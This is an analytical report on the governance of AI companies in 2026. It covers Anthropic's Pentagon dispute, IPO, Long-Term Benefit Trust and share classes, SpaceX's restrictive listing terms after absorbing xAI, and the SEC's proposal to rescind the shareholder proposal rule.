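On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the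 executive. Weinger expected the government to appeal Lin's decision too. The two sides had announced no settlement or new contract.

The outcome matters to shareholders of other AI companies. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. If the majority's reading stands, a board that limits military use of its models risks being shut out of all Pentagon work, and directors will have a stronger financial argument for giving in. Investors who ask Alphabet or Microsoft for similar limits would have to persuade other shareholders to accept that risk.

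### From $380 billion to $1.5 trillion

The collapse in value that some investors feared did not happen. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May. On November 18 Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 each for its stock market listing. That was above the expected range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). At that price, the 956 million shares that Anthropic itself sold brought in about $79 billion. (Valuations include newly raised money, so an early investor's shares gained less than the company's total value did.)

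Sales grew quickly as well. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) that third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, nearly as much as the full-year rate Reuters had reported in March. The dispute may have brought in some customers. Claude became the most downloaded app in Apple's store in the days after the refusal, and the company said it had a record number of new users. But consumers supplied a small part of its revenue, so they cannot explain much of the growth.

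None of this shows that refusing the Pentagon cost Anthropic nothing, because nobody knows what the company would have been worth if it had signed. Demand for AI was rising rapidly, and OpenAI, which did sign, was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Even a loss of $75 billion, or 5% of Anthropic's value in November, could easily go unnoticed in such a large rise.

Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but it had an incentive to emphasize the damage while it was suing the government. It also had an incentive to reassure customers in March, when it said the vast majority of them were unaffected. Both statements could be true if cautious companies left even though the designation did not apply to them.

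Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it might suffer "material revenue losses", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It also said the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings do not show how much business Anthropic had lost.

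The prospectus describes another government action that affected far more customers. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled them for everyone to make sure it complied. The department later lifted the restrictions. The published accounts do not show that the restrictions were connected to the Pentagon dispute, but they show how much power the government has over an AI developer even when the government is not a major customer.

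Anthropic could also afford to refuse more easily than most companies. The contract provided about 1% of its revenue, it had just raised $30 billion, and business customers were buying more every month. A company like Palantir, which gets over half its revenue from governments, would have risked far more revenue by refusing the same demand.

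## Anthropic's trust and share classes

During the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic's investors held one of the seven board seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, had the right to fill four. Anthropic created the trust in 2023 to make its directors answer to someone besides shareholders. When the company listed its shares in November 2026, the trust kept its four seats, and Anthropic's seven founders gained control of nearly everything else that shareholders vote on.

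### The trust as designed in 2023

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors could already weigh the public interest against profit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argued that this wasn't enough, because only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors. The company based its argument on externalities, the costs and benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. A customer can bargain with Anthropic over price and terms, but a person harmed by a misused model may never have dealt with the company. The larger the externalities, the less Anthropic expected ordinary corporate governance to protect the public.

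Anthropic created a new kind of shareholder, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors. It is a purpose trust, so its trustees serve a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries. That aim is the same as Anthropic's, to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, while balancing profit against the interests of people the company affects. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), three advisers who helped draft the arrangement, explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trust would at first elect one of five directors, later two, and then three.

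Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. The trustees have since chosen their own successors after consulting the company. Trustees serve one-year terms so that their colleagues regularly reconsider them. They may ask Anthropic for any information reasonably suited to their purpose, but Anthropic may refuse in some cases, including to protect confidential customer information. That exception could limit what trustees learn about military work, because much of the information they would want belongs to the customer.

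Anthropic expected the trust to deal with extreme events rather than daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It gave the example of making sure that managers check new models for catastrophic risks before rushing to market. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the 2026 listing documents give the trustees no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. The trustees choose directors and give advice. Someone who objects to a defence contract could ask them to appoint more sceptical directors, but they could not cancel the contract.

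### Slow appointments and a brief majority

The trust was slow to use its powers. It was due to elect its first director in 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the appointment of Jay Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent, until May 2024. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 forum post, pointed out that two founding trustees had also left without being replaced. They were Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher.

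Under the charter described in that post, the trust could elect three of five directors from November 2024, but it did not obtain a majority until about 17 months later. By then the board had seven seats. The trust's fourth appointee, Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, joined on April 14, 2026, and *The Trust*, an anonymous blog post, gives that date for the majority.

The majority lasted only about a month, because Kreps resigned in May. His seat was still empty in early October, according to a forum post by loops that lists the remaining directors. The trust's appointees were Narasimhan, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft. Anthropic did not say that the trust had chosen Liddell, but loops worked it out by elimination. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, the investors'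 director. The charter let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so Dario Amodei would have decided if the two groups of three had split over delaying a model.

The trustees could have prevented this by filling the seat. Their right to elect a majority of the board gives no protection while seats are empty. Finding someone may have been hard, though, since loops presumes that Kreps left over a conflict of interest, and many people who understand the AI industry also have money in it.

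The trust's membership has also changed completely except for its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. When Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, joined the trust, Anthropic announced that two more founding trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, had finished their terms. Cuéllar was a trustee in April 2026 but had left by October. The trustees in October, besides Shah, were Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. One of the five places was vacant.

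None of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety, as Christiano was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the listing documents, concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees who only pick directors arguably need judgment and independence more than technical knowledge. But the directors they have picked come from business too, so a board facing a hard question about a model's dangers would depend heavily on what Anthropic's own researchers told it.

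### Who holds which shares

In September 2026 Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a new share for the founders, modeled on Palantir's. The company now has five classes of common stock, described on the cover of its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
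| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company the seven founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |

Class F and Class T each consist of a single share. The Class A and Class F percentages apply to matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of three directors. The trust elects the other four separately, so its power does not reduce the founders' 50.1%.

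The founders' share keeps its percentage no matter how much new stock Anthropic issues. A majority of the founders decides how to vote it, and if they can't agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock, and the special share lets them do so without losing control.

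The founders also own ordinary Class A stock, about 240 million shares each. At the listing price Anthropic had around 18 billion shares, and the non-voting stakes of Amazon, Google and a company benefit fund make up about a third. The founders' ordinary shares are therefore around a seventh of Class A, which adds about 7 points to their 50.1% of the general vote, for a total of roughly 57% if they all agree.

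After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owned 13.4% (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), but neither has a general vote. This keeps two large competitors in AI and cloud computing from choosing Anthropic's directors. Shares they sell to an unaffiliated buyer usually become Class A, so more of the stock will carry votes over time. All the Class A shares together will still have no more than 49.9% of the votes.

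Anthropic told buyers that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes. It also qualifies as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, a status that exempts companies from some requirements for independent directors.

### A proposal on military sales

Suppose an investor bought Class A shares in the listing and wants to file a shareholder proposal asking Anthropic to report on how armed forces use Claude. Under Rule 14a-8, she must have held $25,000 of stock for a year, which is about 300 shares at the listing price. She could qualify in November 2027 at the earliest, probably in time for the 2028 annual meeting, if the rule still exists. Amazon and Google could not use their Class N shares to file such a proposal, because the rule counts only shares that carry a vote on the proposal.

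If the founders cast all their votes against the report, the proposal can win at most about 43%. That also makes it hard to bring the subject back to a vote. To reach the resubmission thresholds of 5%, 15% and 25%, the proposal would need about 12% of the other holders' votes the first time, 35% the second and 58% the third. The 2025 proposal on Microsoft's human rights due diligence won 26%. The same level of support among Anthropic's outside holders would come to about 11% of the total, which would meet the first threshold but not the second. These figures assume that everyone votes. If many small investors don't, the founders' share of the votes cast rises and the thresholds become harder to reach.

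If the founders could not form a majority, their special share would be split in the same proportions as the Class A vote, and outside investors could win. Because there are seven founders, a yes-or-no question can deadlock them only if one of them abstains or leaves.

The trust would have no vote on the proposal because Class T shares don't carry a vote on general matters. The trustees might still consider the result when they next choose a director. The proposal would be advisory even if it passed, so the board could decline to write the report.

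### Replacing a director

Shareholders who lost confidence in Hastings could not remove him in an ordinary election, because the trust fills his seat. Zinner notes that the trust needs additional approval to fill one of its four seats.

An investor who wanted to replace Dario Amodei would have to win a general vote, and the founders have enough votes to keep him. Outside investors had more influence before the listing, when holders of preferred stock elected their own director. The founders can now choose the directors for all three seats that the trust does not fill.

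The trustees cannot remove Amodei from the board either, but the directors they appoint could dismiss him as chief executive, since the board chooses the chief executive. The trust's four appointees could outvote the other three directors, but with one of the trust's seats empty, they could only tie. A tied motion normally fails, even though Amodei could not have broken a tie over his own dismissal, assuming it counted as a conflict of interest.

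If Amodei were dismissed, he could remain a director and would still have a say over the founders' share. He could also draw on any support from employees, which is what brought Sam Altman back to OpenAI. Anthropic would still need its researchers, but the trust's directors would be less exposed to investors' threats than OpenAI's directors were, because Anthropic estimated that it would keep about $117 billion from its listing and a concurrent private share sale.

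### Ending the trust

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and, from the start, included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change it without the trustees' consent. The required majority rose over time because Anthropic expected to need fewer corrections as it gained experience.

*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* gives the figures from the charter of the time. From November 2025, a change to the trust's stock needed either 85% of all votes outside the trust (previously 75%) or separate approval from three groups: holders of 75% of the founders' voting common stock, half of the earliest preferred stock and 75% of the other voting preferred stock. Three-quarters of the directors also had to approve any amendment to the relevant part of the charter, so two trust-appointed directors on a board of five could have blocked one.

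Reports that investors can end the trust with 85% of the vote describe the terms before Anthropic amended its charter in September 2026. Loops found nothing in the amended charter that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent. Loops inferred that any way to dissolve the trust had to be in the trust agreement, a separate document that was not public.

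Anthropic changed its terms again for the listing. Mowshowitz reads the listing documents as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. The founders would act through Class F shares and the employees through Class E shares, which otherwise have few uses. On that reading, the founders cannot end the trust alone. Outside investors cannot end it alone through a general vote either, because all the Class A shares together carry less than half the votes.

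If the trust's directors held back a new model that was expected to earn billions, and the share price fell by a third, outside investors might want to abolish the trust. They would have to persuade the founders, who would then need the employees' support. Each founder's ordinary stock was worth about $20 billion at the listing price, so that fall would cost each of them more than $6 billion on paper. Many employees also own stock, so the people who could overrule the trustees would have the kind of financial interest that the trustees are supposed to lack.

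They might refuse anyway. Many people joined Anthropic because of its position on safety, and the founders have promised most of their shares to others. A staff vote could also protect the trust against founders who had tired of it. Anthropic's staff have a formal role in such a conflict, which OpenAI's staff never had. This could make the conflict more orderly, though staff could still threaten to leave.

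The change also affects the argument of the Harvard paper on OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's, which preferred Anthropic's arrangement because investors could remove the trustees. Fortune described that power in June 2026, before the new terms. If Mowshowitz is right, that power now belongs mainly to insiders, so the trustees have less reason to fear the stock market and more reason to keep the support of the founders and staff.

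### Suing over the public purpose

A court could in theory intervene if Anthropic's directors ignored its public purpose. Delaware allows only shareholders to sue over how a public benefit corporation's directors balance profit against its other aims. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, the minimum is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

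Listing greatly lowered this barrier. At Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion in May 2026, 2% of the company was worth about $19 billion. Perhaps a handful of investors owned that much. At the listing price, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares, or 0.00013% of the company. A small ethical fund or a group of individuals could afford that. The threshold depends on shares owned rather than votes, so Amazon and Google qualify too.

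The public does not qualify, although Anthropic created the trust because people outside the company cannot hold its directors to account. The trust probably doesn't qualify either, because it holds one share with no market price. It would need to join shareholders who meet the threshold. Its remedy is to replace the directors it elected.

A plaintiff who could afford to sue would probably still lose, because Delaware law protects informed and disinterested decisions. For example, if directors read and discussed a model's safety evaluations before deciding to release it despite some risk of misuse, a judge would be unlikely to find that they had failed to balance the company's aims, even if the model later did great harm. A board that never discussed the public purpose would be at greater legal risk, and the plaintiff could then add an oversight claim like the one against Blue Bell's directors.

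The trust agreement also gives Anthropic, and groups of shareholders who have owned enough stock for long enough, the right to enforce it, according to Morley and colleagues. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* raised the concern that investors could use this right to control the trustees, but later reported an independent opinion that such provisions are normal in Delaware and matter only if trustees break the trust's rules. Two state attorneys general can enforce OpenAI's safety conditions, and they are stronger enforcers than shareholders. Anthropic began as a business, so it had no charitable assets to bring such officials into its restructuring.

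### The trust's record on safety

The trust reportedly had some influence on Anthropic's decision to limit the release of one model. That would fit its advisory role, and directors have reason to listen to the people who appoint them. But managers may have wanted a limited release anyway, so it is hard to tell how much the trust mattered. The best test of its influence would be a decision that the trust supported and managers opposed.

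On paper, the trust had a role in the largest change to Anthropic's safety policy. The Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in 2023, committed Anthropic to pausing work on more capable models if its safety measures did not keep up. The board had to approve any changes to the policy after consulting the trust. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. *The Trust* dates the change to February 24, the same day Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline, although the two concerned different policies.

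The trustees therefore had a right to be heard but no veto, and their appointees were not yet a majority of the board. The appointees became a majority seven weeks later, and for about a month they could have pressed the company to restore the commitments. They may have agreed with the change, or thought a new majority should not begin by reversing company policy.

One reasonable argument for dropping such a promise is that a company that stops alone may let less careful competitors take the lead without making anyone safer. *The Trust* adds that a fixed limit gives a company an incentive to misreport how close it is to that limit. But a promise to pause only if others do is worth little when no agreement to pause exists, and outsiders can no longer point to a limit that Anthropic said it would observe even if its competitors did not.

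By the time of the listing, this had become part of what Anthropic told investors. According to Mowshowitz, the company says it will accept outside evaluators embedded in its work, but will adopt the other measures for pacing frontier development only if the whole industry does. He also describes its core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning using AI to build better AI, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. A trust that wanted to slow the company down would have to overturn much more than a single product decision.

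### Doubts about the trust, and the case for the founders

Critics questioned the trust's power well before the listing. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, another forum post, objected that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked, and had not published the details of how they could overrule it. It also warned, with OpenAI in mind, that real power in an AI company may differ from what the documents say. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, whose writer shared these worries, later judged the charter's thresholds reasonable but still called for Anthropic to publish the trust agreement or let a trusted outsider read it. More than two years later, loops asked for the same document, along with a voting agreement that might limit whom the trust can appoint.

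That criticism is hard to answer, because keeping the agreement secret protects no obvious commercial interest. Anthropic could reasonably have kept it private while testing the design. But once the company was asking the public for tens of billions of dollars and presenting the trust as a safeguard, buyers had good reason to want to see the terms.

SOC Investment Group, which has also filed an AI proposal at Amazon, wrote letters urging that the offering be postponed. The timing made sense because, before a listing, a company needs investors to buy and may change its terms to attract them. Afterwards, Class A holders can sell their shares to each other but can't outvote the founders. Anthropic went ahead with the offering on schedule.

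Anthropic's listing documents warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Lichtenberg notes, but the business plan Mowshowitz describes depends on using AI to build better AI, which could bring such risks closer. The company also dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, giving up one way of showing that it would stop.

Anthropic has long argued that safety and commercial success depend on each other. It said in 2023 that useful safety research requires access to the most advanced models, which are expensive to build, and that only a successful company can persuade competitors to raise their standards. This explains why Anthropic competes, but not when it would give up a commercial advantage for safety, which is the situation the trust exists to address.

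Supporters of the founders' share argue that it protects the mission from stock market pressure. The News International's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) described the structure as a safeguard for Anthropic's long-term safety mission, and The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* cited two people who said it would help insulate the founders from outside shareholders. The trust's four seats already kept investors from taking over the board, but without the founders' share, investors could have elected the other three directors and passed advisory proposals calling for faster releases or looser limits on military use. Supporters can point to a recent example, the founders' refusal of the Pentagon at some risk to the business.

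Founder control does not stop the founders themselves from weakening safety commitments, however. If they decided to accept the terms they refused in February, Class A holders who had invested because of that refusal could not stop them. Alphabet's founders also had the votes to resist outside pressure, but Google still dropped its pledge on weapons. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) asked who could say no when profit and the mission collide. On most questions the founders can refuse investors' demands, but the trust can block the founders only through directors who are willing to oppose them.

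Anthropic also faces market pressure that doesn't come from shareholder votes. It has about $900 billion in spending commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and Zinner puts the amount due in the twelve months after September 2026 at $70.7 billion. Several suppliers also own its stock, and their contracts set conditions for financing and for what happens if Anthropic doesn't pay its rent. There is no evidence that any supplier has used those rights to influence a safety decision. But Anthropic needs its next model to sell in order to pay these bills, and a long pause would be very expensive even if no shareholder complained.

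Investors accepted the terms readily, and the shares closed at $88.91 on November 20, above the listing price. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the US had more than one class of stock, according to figures Lichtenberg cites from the finance professor Jay Ritter, so buyers were used to having few votes. They were less familiar with a board majority that answers to neither the founders nor the market. They may have expected the trust to use that majority rarely, or wanted the stock enough not to mind.

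## SpaceX's listing and the plan to withdraw the shareholder proposal rule

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought the AI developer xAI in February 2026 and listed its shares on June 12. It sold them at $135 each, which raised a record $75 billion and valued the company at $1.77 trillion, according to The Daily Record's *Musk's SpaceX prices record $75B IPO at $135 a share* (2026). Under SpaceX's bylaws, shareholders need about $53 billion of stock to file a proposal or to sue on the company's behalf. Investors who bought Anthropic's shares five months after SpaceX's listing also got little voting power, but they will eventually be able to file a proposal with a few hundred shares.

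### The toolkit at SpaceX

The public bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each, while Class B shares carry ten. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk held about 82.4% of the votes after the offering. He is also chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. According to SpaceX's prospectus, *Space Exploration Technologies*, Class B holders elect 51% of the directors by themselves, and only they can remove Musk from the board or from his posts as chief executive and chairman. Musk owns most of the Class B shares, so nobody can remove him from these positions without his consent.

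Most of the other limits come from Texas law. SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, according to Fortune (2026). In 2025, Texas allowed listed companies to set much higher thresholds for shareholder action, and SpaceX wrote them into its bylaws.

| Tool | Usual position | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory proposal | $2,000 to $25,000 of stock, held for one to three years | 3% of voting shares, held for six months, and a campaign aimed at holders of 67% of the votes |
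| Election of directors | Outside holders can defeat a nominee at many companies | Musk can elect the whole board |
| Derivative suit | No minimum holding in Delaware | 3% of all shares |
| Suit for misleading investors | Often a class action in federal court | Individual claims only, normally in a Texas business court, without a jury |

At the listing price, 3% of SpaceX was about 393 million shares, roughly 70% of the shares it sold in the offering. Investors may pool their holdings to reach the threshold, but that would rarely be enough. The 34 co-filers behind Zevin's proposal at Alphabet together held $2.2 billion of stock, about 4% of what they would need at SpaceX.

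To meet the campaign requirement, an investor must approach holders of 67% of the votes. Shareholders other than Musk hold 17.6% combined, so the investor has to ask Musk himself for support. If he votes no, the proposal can win at most 17.6%.

*Amuse on X*, a newsletter that supports Musk, put the Texas threshold at $1 million of stock or 3% of the shares (*Why SpaceX's S-1 Is the Century's Most Important Corporate Document*). Many small funds could meet a $1 million threshold, but SpaceX's amended prospectus mentions only the 3%.

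It is unclear how these bylaws fit with the federal rule. Under Rule 14a-8, someone who bought $25,000 of SpaceX stock in the listing, or about 186 shares, could qualify to file a proposal in June 2027. The company might respond that the shareholder had not met the Texas threshold. By June 2026 nobody had challenged that part of the Texas statute in court, but SpaceX told investors it expected a challenge. If the SEC withdraws Rule 14a-8, the shareholder will no longer be able to rely on it and will have to meet the Texas threshold.

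SpaceX shareholders must sue in the Texas Business Court, even over federal securities law. Congress gave federal courts exclusive authority over claims under the Exchange Act of 1934, but SpaceX believes investors can waive the right to bring those claims in federal court. It acknowledges that its position is "untested". If a court issues a final ruling refusing to transfer a case to the business court, the dispute goes to arbitration. Without such a ruling, shareholders can start arbitration only if the company agrees.

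Critics simplify a little when they call SpaceX's rules mandatory arbitration, since arbitration is the fallback. Their main objection still applies to cases that reach arbitration, which one critic told Fortune takes away the right to appeal. The ban on class actions probably matters more to small investors. Someone who lost $5,000 because of a misleading statement would have to pay for a case alone, and SpaceX warned that the cost could exceed the amount at stake. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) described SpaceX as the first major company to go public using a new SEC policy on shareholder arbitration.

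An investor with $53 billion of stock would also find it hard to prove a case. Texas law presumes that directors acted in good faith and on an informed basis, and the plaintiff must show fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers. The suit against Blue Bell's directors, who had no system for monitoring food safety, would be hard to fit into any of those categories.

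Bruce Herbert, who runs an investment firm in Seattle, told Reuters that the structure "closes the voting door, the courthouse door and the proposal door simultaneously" (Sen, Kerber and McGee). The 3% rule in the bylaws does not apply to director nominations, so an investor can still propose a candidate for the board, but Musk has the votes to defeat anyone he doesn't want.

### What SpaceX disclosed about AI safety and defence

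SpaceX described the risks of its AI products at some length. It acknowledged that the less restrained settings of xAI's chatbot Grok, called "Spicy" and "Unhinged", could produce explicit content, misinformation and exploitative imagery. Authorities in several countries were investigating allegations that people had used its AI to make explicit images of others without their consent or sexualized images of children. Ireland's data protection regulator had opened a large inquiry into Grok in February 2026, and the US Federal Trade Commission was examining how AI companies test chatbots that act as companions to children.

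SpaceX also listed AI deception and the use of its models in cyberattacks as risks. It mainly described the consequences for the company, such as fines, lawsuits and lost markets. That is normal in a prospectus, but shareholders cannot tell from a list of possible harms when the company would hold back a model or switch off a feature.

US federal agencies, civilian and military, supplied about a fifth of SpaceX's revenue in 2025. In July 2025, before the merger, the Pentagon awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, similar to those of OpenAI and Anthropic. SpaceX warned investors that close ties with the military could put off consumers and foreign governments and make its facilities targets.

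SpaceX also warned that customers might hesitate to rely on its satellite connectivity or defence-related services if they thought it might restrict them for political reasons. The Pentagon made a similar complaint about Anthropic. SpaceX therefore has a commercial reason, apart from Musk's own views, to avoid limits like Anthropic's. However, the company also said it might give its own payloads priority over new government launches in order to put AI computing into orbit.

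Musk's control extends to the directors who would oversee AI safety and military contracts. Like Anthropic, SpaceX is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, and it does not expect its pay and nominating committee to consist entirely of independent directors. It also disclosed that some directors may have conflicts of interest because they work for Musk's other companies or sit on their boards. A committee with written responsibility for AI safety or military contracts could still ask Musk useful questions, but its members would owe their seats to him.

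### The objections, and the case for Musk's control

The labor-linked SOC Investment Group wrote to the SEC on May 6 questioning the reliability of SpaceX's financial disclosures. It also suggested that Musk's time in the Trump administration could create a conflict for the regulators reviewing them, Binnie reported for Reuters. In June it sent investors a letter urging caution. According to Board Stewardship's *Activist Shareholder Group Raises Governance Concerns Over SpaceX*, the group's concerns included Musk's voting power, the arbitration terms and the ownership needed to file a shareholder proposal.

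Four days after the listing, SOC wrote to the SEC again, this time about AI. It said SpaceX's filing omitted the departures of xAI co-founders after the merger (Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026)). SpaceX had warned that its AI business might experience "leadership turnover", but buyers could not tell from this that founders had already left. The omission could matter for safety as well as value, since new leaders may change how a developer tests its models.

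SOC did not own SpaceX shares, and SpaceX did not immediately respond to a request for comment on SOC's May letter, according to Accounting Today's *SpaceX financials flagged as concern to SEC*. Much larger investors had similar concerns. In May the heads of New York's state and city pension systems and of CalPERS, California's public pension fund, wrote to Musk on behalf of funds with more than $1 trillion in assets (Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, 2026). They asked for one vote per share or an expiry date for the extra votes, a mostly independent board with a separate chair, no compulsory arbitration, and independent review of deals with Musk's other companies, according to the NYC Comptroller. SpaceX's June prospectus kept the ten-vote shares, the combined chair and chief executive roles, and the arbitration clause.

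On June 11, the day SpaceX set its price, the Council of Institutional Investors and 13 state financial officers made another appeal (Maryland Comptroller's *Comptroller Lierman Joins Coalition of 13 State Financial Officers* (2026)). By then buyers had accepted the terms, so SpaceX had little reason to change them.

Supporters reply that buyers want Musk in charge. SpaceX told investors that it depends heavily on his vision, and that his large stake gives him a financial reason to make it succeed. On this view, a founder whom shareholders can't remove is better placed to finish projects that will lose money for years, such as AI data centers in orbit. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, called Musk "the Edison of our time" at an investor event (Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Forces Investors to Bet on Musk's Entangled AI Empire* (2026)), though JPMorgan was helping to sell the shares.

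This is a reasonable case for letting Musk win votes, but a weaker one for stopping other shareholders from bringing proposals to a vote. Musk could defeat any proposal with his own shares, so the 3% threshold adds nothing to his control over strategy. It mainly spares him a public count of how many outside investors disagree.

### Why index funds buy the shares anyway

Investors who dislike these terms can decline to buy, but many funds don't pick their own stocks. An index fund aims to match the return of a list of stocks, so it buys roughly what is on the list. If SpaceX makes up 1% of an index, a $100 billion fund that tracks it will hold about $1 billion of SpaceX, whatever the fund's managers think of Musk's voting power. The company that runs the index decides when to add a stock and how much weight to give it. Large indexes usually count only shares that are free to trade, so funds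 may have to buy more as early investors become able to sell.

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the SEC to delay the listing partly because she feared that changes affecting index funds would expose retirees to the risks (Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Calls on SEC to Delay SpaceX IPO* (2026)). Automatic buying by index funds also weakens the usual penalty for poor shareholder rights, a lower share price. Cape Fear Advisors' *The Letter Before the S-1* calls index investors "captive" and argues that they have to press for changes before a listing because they cannot sell afterwards. This helps explain why the pension funds wrote in May.

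Index funds can still vote and talk to management. The largest fund managers may also be the only outside investors to reach SpaceX's 3% threshold for filing proposals. But they very rarely file proposals at any company, so their ability to do so is unlikely to help the religious orders and small ethical funds that usually file them.

### The SEC stops judging exclusions

SpaceX used state law to limit proposals from its own shareholders, while changes at the SEC could limit shareholder proposals at every listed company in the United States.

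In November 2025 SEC staff stopped answering most requests to exclude shareholder proposals, so for the 2026 season companies could mostly decide for themselves. A shareholder who thought an exclusion was wrong had to sue, which can cost far more than filing a proposal. McRitchie (2026), in *Lobby Day*, describes the change as pushing disputes toward the courts. (He is the investor who sued Meta over its duties to diversified shareholders.)

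The effect on the number of proposals varied by company. In 2026, unlike the year before, Amazon kept every proposal it wanted to exclude off its ballot, while Alphabet still put ten to a vote. Counting the proposals on ballots would understate the effect if some investors never filed because they expected an exclusion, and overstate it if companies settled more proposals privately.

### The plan to rescind Rule 14a-8

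In a December 2025 executive order, the president asked the SEC to consider curbing environmental, social and governance shareholder proposals. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said in July 2026 that the agency was reviewing its approach, according to ESG Dive, and the White House received a draft in late August. On September 16 the SEC proposed rescinding all of Rule 14a-8, the shareholder proposal rule. State law and each company's charter and bylaws would then determine whether shareholders could make proposals and on what terms.

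The SEC argues that it never had the power to adopt the rule. Section 14(a) of the Exchange Act lets it regulate how companies ask shareholders for their votes. According to Ballotpedia, a spokesperson for Atkins said the rule exceeds that authority and "infringes upon state laws". Opponents of the withdrawal can reply that most shareholders vote by proxy before the meeting, so regulating what appears on the proxy card is part of regulating how companies ask for votes. The rule dates from 1942, and the SEC has enforced it under presidents of both parties.

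Rescission would be harder to reverse if the SEC declared the rule unlawful than if it dropped the rule as too expensive. A future commission might need Congress to pass a statute before it could restore the rule. Even some supporters of rescission have called for such a law, according to McRitchie.

The SEC estimates that ending the rule would save about $39.6 million a year, or roughly $49,000 per proposal, which implies about 800 proposals a year. Spending $49,000 is trivial for Amazon but more noticeable for a small company, which may need outside lawyers to handle a proposal. McRitchie objects that the SEC put no dollar value on any benefit of the rule. That omission biases the calculation toward ending the rule.

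The SEC also wants to change Rule 14a-4, which governs how management uses the votes that shareholders entrust to it. An investor whose proposal the company leaves off the ballot may still be able to raise it at the meeting. Under the proposed rule, management could vote other shareholders' proxies on that proposal as it liked, unless those shareholders had ticked a box to withhold permission. If 90% of the votes arrived on the company's proxy cards and nobody ticked the box, management could cast all of them against the proposal, including those of shareholders who would have supported it. The investor could avoid this only by paying to send out its own proxy cards. In its release, the SEC considers reversing the default or giving each proposal its own box, but only as alternatives to its plan.

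The investor group ICCR called the plan "an attack on the fundamental rights of shareholders", and As You Sow (2026), which files many environmental and social proposals, also condemned it. Others fear that states would compete for company registrations by weakening shareholders' rights, a "race to the bottom" (Law360's *Investors Wary Of State Shareholder Proposal Retrenchment*). SpaceX's move to Texas supports that concern. Investors could in theory resist by paying less for shares in companies that give shareholders weak rights, but SpaceX raised a record sum under some of the strictest terms available.

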